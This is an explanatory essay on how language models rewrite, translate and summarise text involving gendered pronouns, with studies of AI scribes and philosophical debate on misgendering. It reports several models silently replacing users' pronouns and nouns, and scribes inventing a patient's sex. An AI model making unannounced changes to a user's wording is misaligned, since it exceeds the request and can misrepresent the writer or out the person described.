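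Because of the change, readers will probably also misunderstand the quotation, even though it is accurate word for word. In the original, Jenny's "they" refers to Mrs. Thompson. In the rewrite, "they" comes after "she", so Jenny seems to be talking about a team.

GPT-4o may have misread the message in the same way, since the message never states that "they" refers to one person. "Mrs." also gives a model some reason to write "she", because most people with that title use it, but the message had already used "they" for Mrs. Thompson.

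In another *ProText* example, a message contained no pronoun for a social worker, but Gemini's humorous version referred to "her presence" and "the nice lady". *ProText* attributes this to the stereotype that social workers are women. Another plausible explanation is that Gemini carried over the message's only gendered pronoun, "her", from the writer's grandmother to the social worker, just as models gave the accountant the taxpayer's pronoun in the RUFF stories.

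### Partners, narrators and plurals

The researchers found further changes in 2.2% of the data but left them out of their main rates. Several came from an assumption that couples consist of a man and a woman. In a text about someone called Eli Thompson, who had cooked dinner for "the husband", GPT-4o changed the phrase to "her husband", even though Eli is usually a man's name.

The models also treated some of the texts' narrators as men. When one writer's girlfriend, Emma, had left, they wrote "his partner, Emma". They called another writer, who was about to marry a woman named Kelsey, "an honest man". They didn't always do this. When a third writer announced a wedding and looked forward to calling Joselyn "my wife", GPT-4o wrote about "their engagement".

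Hobbies and errands had a similar effect. GPT-4o used "himself" for a narrator who had been hunting and "his" for one who had been to the barber.

Gemini also rewrote singular "they" as plural. It changed a roofer who "came pretty quickly" to "these guys", and one bad journalist to several. In a third text, the writer had just met Mr. Jackson next door and thought "they seem fine", which Gemini rewrote to be about "the Jacksons".

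This last change makes the text more coherent, because "they" fits a family better than it fits a "Mr.", but the rewrite is no longer about one person. It keeps the pronoun, so a program that only looked for "they" would miss the change.

### From "fireman" to "firefighter"

Sometimes a model changes the noun instead of the pronoun. In *Analyzing values about gendered language reform in LLMs' revisions*, Watson, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied words for people's roles that come in three versions, such as "fireman", "firewoman" and "firefighter". They took 527 sentences from personal "About Me" pages and wrote each one three times, once with each version of the noun. They asked four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, to revise the sentences for a friend.

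The request described the friend in one of three ways:

| Information about the friend | Wording for a woman who uses "she" |
|---|---|
| Pronoun used in passing | "My friend is writing her 'About Me' page." |
| Pronoun declared | "My friend who uses she/her pronouns is writing an 'About Me' page." |
| Gender declared | "My friend who is a woman is writing an 'About Me' page." |

With equivalent wordings for men who use "he" and nonbinary people who use "they", this made 14,229 prompts.

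The models replaced gendered nouns more often than neutral ones, usually with a neutral word. If the friend was nonbinary or used "they", the replacement was almost always neutral. If the noun clashed with "he" or "she", the models used either a neutral word or the gendered version that matched the friend.

Declaring the pronoun made a revision more likely than using it in passing did. In one pair of prompts, a model left "fireman" alone when the request only used the friend's pronoun, but changed it to "firefighter" when the request declared the same pronoun.

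The size of the effect comes from a logistic regression, a statistical model of the odds that a noun gets revised. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If $\beta$ is the coefficient for declaring the pronoun, then

$$\text{odds with a declaration}=e^{\beta}\times\text{odds with the pronoun used in passing}$$

The coefficient was 2.40 for GPT-4o and about 0.95 for each of the other three models. A declaration therefore multiplied the odds of revision by about 11 for GPT-4o and by about 2.6 for the others. If a noun had a 10% chance of revision when the request only used the pronoun, a declaration would raise that chance to about 55% for GPT-4o and 22% for the others.

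Declarations also led to more gendered replacements, as well as more neutral ones, so they seem to make the friend's gender matter more in the model's choice of words. In the role-noun study, the models kept the pronoun and changed the noun. This is roughly the reverse of Sophia's case, where Claude kept the name and changed the pronoun to fit. Changing the noun isn't always what the person wants, since someone who writes "fireman" on his own page may like the word.

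The models also gave reasons for their revisions, which makes these changes easier to notice than Claude's. But the reasons depended on the wording of the request. Watson and colleagues examined cases where a model replaced a gendered noun with its neutral version. When the request declared the pronoun, 58% of the sentences justifying the choice mentioned inclusiveness, compared with 43% when the request only used the pronoun. The share mentioning professionalism was 8% when the pronoun was declared and 20% when it was only used.

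An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Do language models practice what they preach?* (Watson, Lee and colleagues, 2025), measured how likely models were to choose singular "they" for a named person. When the prompt asked for "correct" or "natural" language, the results were closer to those for prompts asking the model to sound conservative than for prompts asking it to sound progressive. The sentences gave no pronoun for the person, so the study doesn't show that models would replace one. But "make this sound more natural" is a common request, and it may lead models to replace "they" more often than a request for journalism or humour would.

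### Meeting summaries

A meeting usually involves several people, so a summary can go wrong in more ways than a rewrite of a short message. Sitaram and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise invented meeting transcripts, 20 in each language, that native speakers had checked and corrected. Native speakers of 27 languages and dialects then judged the summaries.

| Averages across languages | No special instructions | With instructions about gender |
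|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a gender mistake | 26% | 14% |
| Summaries with a gender assumption | 70% | 24% |
| Quality, from 0 to 2 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

A mistake contradicts a gender given in the transcript, while an assumption adds a gender where the transcript gives none. The researchers wrote separate instructions for each language with help from native speakers. For German, for example, they recommended using neutral nouns, and using the gender asterisk (as in "Kolleg\*innen", colleagues) only if the user had already used it.

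The instructions removed about two thirds of the assumptions but fewer than half of the mistakes, probably because neutral wording is enough to avoid an assumption, while avoiding a mistake can require the model to keep track of who is who. In Spanish, Hungarian, Russian and Ukrainian, people found slightly more mistakes with the instructions than without them, but GPT-4o's evaluations showed improvements in all four.

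The 26% is an average over many languages, not a rate for English. In some of those languages, verbs and adjectives also mark a person's gender, so a model has more words to get wrong.

### Translation

A user who can't read the original has almost no chance of noticing a changed pronoun. *MiTTenS* (Robinson, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a German passage about a professor called Tacettin Güntekin. The passage uses "er" (he) for the professor, but the English translation uses "she".

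Seven systems were tested in December 2023 on passages that made one person's gender clear. Their accuracy on gender when translating into English ranged from 92.7% for a small Mistral model to 99.1% for GPT-4. All seven did worse when the translation called for "she" than when it called for "he".

The averages obscure some very low scores. Each system's lowest accuracy for any combination of language, gender and type of passage was also reported, and it ranged from 14.3% to 71.4% across systems. Those two figures match one in seven and five in seven, so each may be based on only a handful of passages.

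One difficult type was a Spanish sentence that reveals the person's gender only at the end. It might begin with "Vino de inmediato" (came right away) and later call the person "una buena bibliotecaria" (a good female librarian). The English translation has to begin with "she", so a system that chooses the pronoun without using the end of the sentence has to guess. All of these systems are now old, so the figures are more useful for illustrating the problem than for judging current translation.

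### Notes from medical consultations

The best count from commercial products comes from a study of AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a consultation. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three scribes and collected 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for errors, and models from two families then tried to refute each suspected error. In random samples of the errors that were not refuted, a physician on the research team confirmed 20 of 21, and a clinician not involved in the study confirmed 12 of 12.

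The researchers recorded 93 cases of an invented name or sex. Many were repeats of the same error, and removing these left about 49, in 34 of the 142 consultations. The note for one patient, who gave his name as John Smith, described him as "a 32-year-old woman". Several notes described the patient as female from the first line when nothing in the consultation had indicated a gender.

These figures count errors in names and sexes together, so they don't give a rate for wrong gender. One error was to name a patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug, when the patient's name was inaudible. Most of the errors seem to fill in missing information rather than contradict anything the patient had said, which makes the ones about sex closer to gendering than to silent substitution.

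The John Smith case is different because the gender in the note doesn't match the name, which a text-based stereotype can't easily explain. This scribe worked from audio, so it may have inferred gender from the speaker's voice, though Fox and colleagues don't investigate the cause. A physician interviewed for *Can the Administrative Loads of Physicians be Alleviated by AI-Facilitated Clinical Documentation?* reported a similar problem with DAX, Microsoft's scribe, which could confuse a patient's gender "if it's a woman that has a lower tone of voice". Tests that use only written prompts can't detect inferences from voice.

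*Clinical Note Generation From Doctor-Patient Conversations Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* found that several small models mostly assumed the patient was male when the conversation left the gender unclear.

None of the three scribes had access to a patient record. In a hospital, the record might supply the patient's name, sex and pronouns, which would make many of these guesses unnecessary. Without records, the study also couldn't test what a scribe does when the record and the conversation disagree.

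Doctors also report wrong pronouns in live use, though they give no rate. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) was a randomised trial with 238 physicians, some of whom used DAX or a competing scribe called Nabla. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the physicians reported that the notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, most commonly omissions and pronoun errors.

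Some of these errors may occur because several people are in the room and the system confuses one with another. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians describe correcting wrong pronouns, as well as notes that attributed a relative's symptoms to the patient. In one case, the AI scribe recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's own.

One physician in *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* dictates a single line, similar to a pronoun declaration, before entering the room so that the scribe gets the pronouns right. The physician does this because pronouns are harder to change afterwards.

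## Should a model follow the given pronoun or infer one?

A physician who dictates a patient's pronouns to an AI scribe expects the scribe to use them. But people sometimes dictate or type the wrong pronoun, and a model that kept every given pronoun would repeat those mistakes. Whether a model should follow the given pronoun or infer one depends on how likely a mistake is, how much harm a wrong change does, and whether the model can ask.

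### The case for following

Unlike the model, the writer usually knows the person. A colleague who writes about Sophia has probably met Sophia, or at least seen an email signature. The model has a name and a base rate, the share of people with that name who use each pronoun. Even an accurate base rate can lead the model to the wrong pronoun for the Sophia in the text.

People make this kind of bad inference too. In a *London Review of Books* review of *What's Your Pronoun?* (2020), the philosopher Amia Srinivasan describes an editor at the paper who used to call her "he" when her articles passed through the office, because he assumed that philosophers were men.

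What models have learned about gender may also be unreliable. Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025), in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, gave 16 models openings such as "The person who has testosterone is" and measured the probability of endings like "a man" or "nonbinary". Most of the models tied gender closely to sex, and larger models did so more strongly. Some linked sex characteristics more strongly to random nouns for non-human things than to words such as "nonbinary" and "genderqueer". These results suggest that a model's guess is least reliable for the people whose pronouns are hardest to guess, but the study tested word associations, not how often a model would change a pronoun.

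A wrong change also harms the user. Kirk-Giannini and Glanzberg, in *Pronouns and Gender*, draw on Renée Bolinger's account of slurs, which starts from what listeners infer when a speaker chooses one word over another. Someone who says "aubergine" instead of "eggplant" is probably British, and someone who calls a trans man "she" may seem hostile to trans people, or at least careless. If a user types "his" in a letter about Sophia and a model changes it to "her", Sophia will draw that conclusion about the user who signed the letter.

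Finally, a user who asks for the next paragraph hasn't asked for changes to the last one, so an unannounced edit goes beyond the request even when it is correct.

### The case for inferring

Srinivasan's other example supports inferring the pronoun instead. Judith Butler, whose work on gender is among the best known in philosophy, once drafted a reply to a commentary by Srinivasan. The draft called Srinivasan "he" and, a few lines later, stressed how important it is to learn people's pronouns. If Butler can make this mistake, anyone can, and a model that always followed the given pronoun would have left it in. But inference might not have fixed it either, because the draft used only Srinivasan's surname, and a model guessing from "philosopher" could also have chosen "he".

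A mismatched pronoun can also mislead readers, who may look for a man the text hasn't mentioned. And if Sophia uses "she", a stray "his" misgenders her, so leaving the text unchanged can do harm.

Users expect a model to correct "teh" without discussing it, and because "teh" isn't a word, the correction is unlikely to change the meaning. Replacing "his" with "her", however, changes what the sentence conveys about Sophia. If "his" is likely to confuse readers, the writer could add that Sophia uses he/him, though whether to disclose that is up to the writer and Sophia.

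### Putting numbers on the choice

Suppose the given pronoun is deliberate with probability $p$, a wrong change costs $C$, and an uncorrected slip costs $S$. A model that silently changes the pronoun does harm only if it was deliberate, so the expected cost is $pC$. A model that keeps it and says nothing does harm only if it was a slip, which costs $(1-p)S$ on average. The silent change therefore pays only when

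$$(1-p)S>pC,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p<\frac{S}{S+C}$$

With the invented values $p=0.1$, $C=20$ and $S=1$, nine out of ten such pronouns are slips, but keeping them is still better because the average loss is 0.9, compared with 2 for changing them. For these values of $C$ and $S$, a silent change is better only if the pronoun has less than a 1 in 21 chance (just under 5%) of being deliberate.

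The model can also keep the pronoun and flag it in one line. If reading the line costs the user 0.1 and the user then fixes any slip, the expected costs are:

| Chance that the pronoun is deliberate | Change silently | Keep silently | Keep and flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 19.8 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 33% | 6.6 | 0.67 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

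Under the earlier assumptions about slips, the Sophia prompt is close to the 33% row. Flagging is the best option between 0.5% and 90%. Above that range, the model should keep the pronoun without comment, and below it, a silent change would be reasonable.

This conclusion depends mostly on the ratio of 20 to 1. If a slip that misgenders a Sophia who uses "she" is just as bad as a wrong change, then $S=C$, and silently changing the pronoun is better than silently keeping it whenever a slip is the more likely explanation. A wrong change may be worse, because a writer who made a slip can still find it on rereading but may never learn that the model replaced a correct word. Wrong changes also repeatedly affect the same people, such as Sophias who use "he". Nobody has measured how bad either error is, so a ratio of 20 could be far too high or too low.

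The expected loss from flagging depends much less on the ratio. In the 33% row it is 0.1 whether $S$ is 1 or 20, provided the user reads the note. If users read only 80% of such notes, the loss in the 10% row rises to $0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.9=0.26$. If the model instead changed the pronoun and then reported it, the loss would be $0.8\times0.1+0.2\times2=0.48$. So once a model mentions the pronoun, the choice between keeping and changing it matters only for users who skip the note. In an automated system where nobody reads the notes, the choice is the same as between keeping and changing the pronoun silently.

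With these values, 200 unnecessary flags together do as much harm as one wrong change, and most of them will reach people who write about a Sophia who uses "he", including Sophia himself. A developer should therefore let the user answer once and have the model remember it.

### Using the pronouns a person asks for

The calculation treats misgendering as a cost, but philosophers disagree about when and why a pronoun wrongs someone.

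Hernandez (2021), in *Gender Affirmation and Loving Attention*, argues for affirming trans people's genders, including through pronouns. On this view, calling a trans woman "she" because one perceives her as a woman means seeing her on her own terms, which society often refuses to do. It also resists the habit of treating words like "she" as information about someone's genitals. Hernandez thinks affirming the genders of cisgender people (those whose gender matches the sex assigned to them at birth) usually has little moral value, since hardly anyone disputes them. Exceptions include Black women, whom others often describe as masculine.

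On this view, the perception behind the word matters. A stranger who calls a trans woman "she" without realising that she is trans may make her feel affirmed, but deserves no moral credit for it. A model that picks "she" from a base rate is at best like that stranger. A user who typed the pronoun on purpose has shown the attention Hernandez has in mind, which is lost if the model changes the pronoun.

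Kukla and Lance (2023) argue in *Telling Gender* that ascribing a gender to someone helps to organise social space and affects that person's autonomy, so it matters for reasons beyond accuracy and hurt feelings.

In *He/She/They/Ze*, Dembroff and Wodak (2018) agree that misgendering is wrong. They argue that people have a duty not to deny anyone's gender identity, but no general duty to affirm it with a pronoun. Calling a woman "Catherine" or "Group Captain" doesn't affirm her gender, and it normally doesn't wrong her. Speakers of Finnish or Hungarian use one pronoun for everyone and wrong nobody by doing so.

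### Dropping "he" and "she"

This distinction allows for Dembroff and Wodak's much more radical proposal that people have a duty not to use gender-specific pronouns for anyone. They begin by arguing that it is wrong to call a genderqueer person (someone who identifies neither exclusively as a man nor exclusively as a woman) "he" or "she". Their reasons are mostly the same as for not calling a trans woman "he". Doing so expresses disrespect and imposes norms that the person rejects.

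Their first argument is about equality. If men and women keep their own pronouns, everyone else must either share one, which is unequal, or have a separate pronoun for each identity. New York City recognised 31 gender identities at the time, and hardly anyone could learn that many pronouns and use them without mistakes.

Guessing a pronoun can also intrude on privacy. Suppose John tells colleagues about a holiday in Hawaii with a partner, and one of them asks, "Is she looking forward to the sun?" Because English grammar made the colleague guess the partner's gender, John now has to either come out as gay or let a falsehood stand.

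The last argument is that gendered pronouns make gender seem relevant to everything. Dembroff and Wodak imagine a language with one pronoun for thin people and another, "fum", for fat people. Its speakers would have to say of the novelist Hilary Mantel, "Fum won the Booker Prize twice." Most people would find that objectionable, so defenders of "he" and "she" need to explain why gender is different.

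Hernandez finds these arguments too weak to support a duty. How many pronouns people can learn is a practical question, and someone who already knows a friend's gender doesn't have to guess. Gendered pronouns can also work against rigid ideas about gender when people use them for trans men and women. Hernandez concludes with a far more modest rule, that people should use neutral pronouns by default for those they don't know.

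The evidence that grammar shapes beliefs about gender is also mixed, as Dembroff and Wodak partly concede. They rely on experiments in which the grammatical gender of a noun affected how people described the object it named. Kirk-Giannini and Glanzberg review the same research alongside a 2005 study that found such an effect for animals but not objects in Italian, and no effect in German. They advise philosophers to wait for more stable results.

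Even Dembroff and Wodak don't want people to start calling everyone "they" immediately. While most women are called "she", calling a trans woman "they" can imply that she isn't really a woman, so they make an exception for such cases. Neutral words can single a person out if nobody else gets them. *We Should All Use They/Them Pronouns ... Eventually*, by Saguy, Williams and colleagues (including Dembroff and Wodak), describes an airport security officer who thanked every other passenger with "sir" or "ma'am" but said only "Thank you" to a gender-nonconforming traveller.

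### Pronouns as markers of sex

Byrne (2023) argues in *Pronoun Problems* that "he" and "she" convey sex. His best evidence is that English uses the same pronouns for people and animals. If a person is plucking their eyebrows in the bathroom while a cat licks itself, "Every animal in the bathroom is grooming herself" is fine only if both are female. Cats have a sex but presumably no gender, so the simplest explanation is that "herself" conveys sex in both cases.

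Byrne distinguishes a person's "linguistically correct" pronouns, which match their sex, from "courtesy" pronouns, which match how they live. His example is Tom, a trans man whose colleagues call him "he". Byrne thinks that calling Tom "she" at work would be cruel and would invade his privacy. But Byrne doubts that two close friends who know Tom's history would wrong him by using "she" in a private discussion of his health where his sex is relevant, because it would communicate nothing false or secret.

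Kirk-Giannini and Glanzberg reject the view that pronouns depend only on sex, though they don't discuss Byrne. In their judgement, a sentence that begins "If Jonah is a transgender man" and then calls Jonah "she" is incorrect English as well as rude. A speaker can also say "I don't know whether Joan is trans; it would be rude to ask her" and be sure that "her" is right without being sure of Joan's sex. Kirk-Giannini and Glanzberg propose that pronouns follow gender for beings that belong to a gendered category, such as adult humans, and sex for other animals. Their theory handles the bathroom sentence just as well. The two theories differ on it only if the person next to the female cat is, for example, a trans woman.

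Neither side has surveyed speakers. Kirk-Giannini and Glanzberg rely on their own judgements and expect speakers to differ. Byrne points out that people who oppose trans women's participation in women's sport often call a trans athlete "he" and don't seem to be making a mistake in English. English speakers may currently follow more than one rule. Kirk-Giannini and Glanzberg argue that this wouldn't make every choice equally good, because a word can be hurtful even if it is correct by the speaker's own rules. Some trans people in a study they cite compared being misgendered to "being punched in the gut".

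### What the dispute changes for a model

Whether pronouns convey sex or gender makes little difference to the sentence about Sophia and "his book". A model that has only a name doesn't know Sophia's sex any better than Sophia's gender, so Byrne's theory doesn't favour "her". If "his" conveys that Sophia is male, the writer is the one in a position to know whether that's true.

A model that wrote "their" whenever a name and a pronoun clashed would repeat the airport officer's mistake, though a developer might take the idea from Dembroff and Wodak's proposal. The model would keep "his" for David but change it for Sophia, only because of their names. A model that avoided pronouns only for people whose pronouns look odd would make the same mistake. Hernandez's neutral default is for people one doesn't know, and the writer, who presumably knows Sophia, has already supplied the pronoun.

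The views lead to different answers when the model has to choose a pronoun itself, or when it has good evidence that the pronoun the user chose isn't the one the person uses.

### Declared pronouns

If the text states that Sophia uses he/him, "he" is very unlikely to be a mistake, and the model should use it without comment. It shouldn't ask again each time the name comes up. The same applies to a declared neopronoun.

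Sources can disagree about a person's pronouns, especially a public figure's. Dembroff and Wodak call the rapper Angel Haze "they". Byrne quotes a 2016 interview in which Haze said that "they" made them sound like four people and that "him" or "her" didn't matter. A model continuing an article about Haze should use the article's pronoun, even if a different one was more common in its training data. If a prompt contains two conflicting statements of someone's pronouns, the model should ask which one is current.

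### A pronoun used with an unexpected name

If a text has used "his" once for Sophia and nothing else shows which pronoun is right, the model should continue with "he" and add a one-line note about the pronoun. If the text has used "he" or "his" for Sophia several times, the note is unnecessary. Where there is no room for a note, as in a tool that inserts text straight into a document, it is better to keep the given pronoun unless the developer has good evidence that nearly all such cases are mistakes.

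### A request to proofread

A user who asks for proofreading has given permission for corrections and is relying on the model to find mistakes, so a missed slip does more harm. With $p=0.1$ and $C=20$ as before, but $S=5$, the expected loss is 4.5 for keeping the pronoun silently, 2 for changing it silently, and still only 0.1 for flagging it. Flagging also suits the task, since people who ask for proofreading expect queries. The model can correct "Sophia opened he book" outright and put a query next to "Sophia opened his book".

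Singular "they" needs special care. When Watson and colleagues asked models ranging from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1 for "correct" or "natural" language, the models gave "they" very little probability for a named person. Newer models may behave differently, but one with the same tendency could treat "they" for Casey as an error when proofreading.

Some people regard singular "they" as a grammatical error. Dembroff and Wodak quote a journalist's objection that "They are my favorite director" would sound crazy about one person. They reply that even if a sentence breaks a rule of grammar, it doesn't follow that one should misgender someone to avoid it. The Associated Press has accepted singular "they" in its style rules since 2017 in limited cases, including for people who ask not to be called "he" or "she". A proofreading model should therefore change "they is" to "they are" and leave the pronoun alone.

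### No pronoun given

Here the model has no wording to preserve, so it should follow Hernandez's default of using neutral language for people one doesn't know. John's story is a good reason for this. If a user asks for help planning a trip with "my partner" and the model wrongly replies with "she", the user has to correct it or accept the mistake. The model can avoid this by using "your partner" or "they".

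The drawback of using "they" for a named person is that it can imply a preference. Byrne observes that "Smith has recorded their new album" typically suggests that Smith prefers "they". In a short text, the model can repeat the name instead, and in a longer one it can ask which pronoun to use. It should apply the same rule to everyone whose pronoun is missing. Guessing "he" for Dr Jones while avoiding pronouns for a colleague with an ambiguous name treats the two differently for no good reason.

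Fiction is an exception because the model can make up a character's gender along with the rest of the character. No choice of gender in a single story misgenders anyone, but a model that made every nurse a woman would still be repeating a stereotype.

### When the user's wording goes against the person's wishes

Suppose a user uploads a biography in which Sophia uses he/him, then asks the model to finish an email that calls Sophia "her". The user most likely forgot. The model should point out the difference rather than silently change "her" to "his", even though the evidence favours "his".

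One reason to keep the given pronoun is that changing it could out someone. In another of Dembroff and Wodak's examples, Asher, a graduate student, is a trans man who is out only to close friends. His advisor, Maria, calls him "she" in front of other people, and correcting her would reveal that he is trans. A friend who writes to Maria might therefore use "she" to protect him. A model that changed the pronoun to "he" based on a private document would out Asher to Maria. It should raise the matter only with the user and leave the email unchanged until the user decides.

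If the user knows Sophia's pronoun and insists on "she", the philosophers' disagreement matters. Dembroff and Wodak would say the user is wronging Sophia, while Byrne would want to know the circumstances. He mentions the writer Christine Benvenuto, who kept using "he" for her former spouse, a trans woman, because she couldn't think of her spouse any other way. Benvenuto doesn't regard this as a failing, and Byrne finds that understandable.

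A model can handle most of these cases without deciding who is right. It can leave the user's sentences as they are, use Sophia's name in the sentences it adds, and tell the user it has done so. By Dembroff and Wodak's standard, a name doesn't deny anyone's gender. Still, the user may find this irritating, and Sophia may notice the missing pronoun. Quotations are simpler. If a novel's villain or a newspaper's source calls Sophia "she", the model should reproduce the word, because changing it would misreport what the person said.

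### Rules written for people

Public rules on pronouns have differed. New York City's guidance, as Byrne quoted it in 2023, required employers to use the name, pronouns and title a person self-identifies with. In 2022, Tennessee's House of Representatives passed a bill under which teachers wouldn't have to use a student's preferred pronoun if it didn't match the student's sex. Two months earlier, TikTok had banned content that targets transgender or nonbinary people through misgendering.

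These rules hold people responsible for the pronouns they use, so it is risky under any of them for a model to change pronouns without telling the user. If a New York employer typed an employee's "ze" and the model changed it to "she", the employer might break the city's rule without knowing it by sending the letter. A developer can't satisfy every jurisdiction with one view about which pronouns people should use, but it can have the model keep the user's pronouns and report any change, so that the person responsible for the text chooses its wording.

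In court, keeping the given pronoun matters even when the person described would reject it. The *Equal Treatment Bench Book*, which guides judges in England and Wales, used to advise respecting a person's gender identity by using appropriate pronouns, and it stated no exceptions. A revision in December 2021 added that victims of domestic abuse or sexual violence may refer to a trans defendant by the sex assigned at birth, if this matches how they experienced the events. It warned that making victims change their language could interfere with their evidence. A transcription tool that "corrected" the pronouns in a witness statement would be altering evidence.
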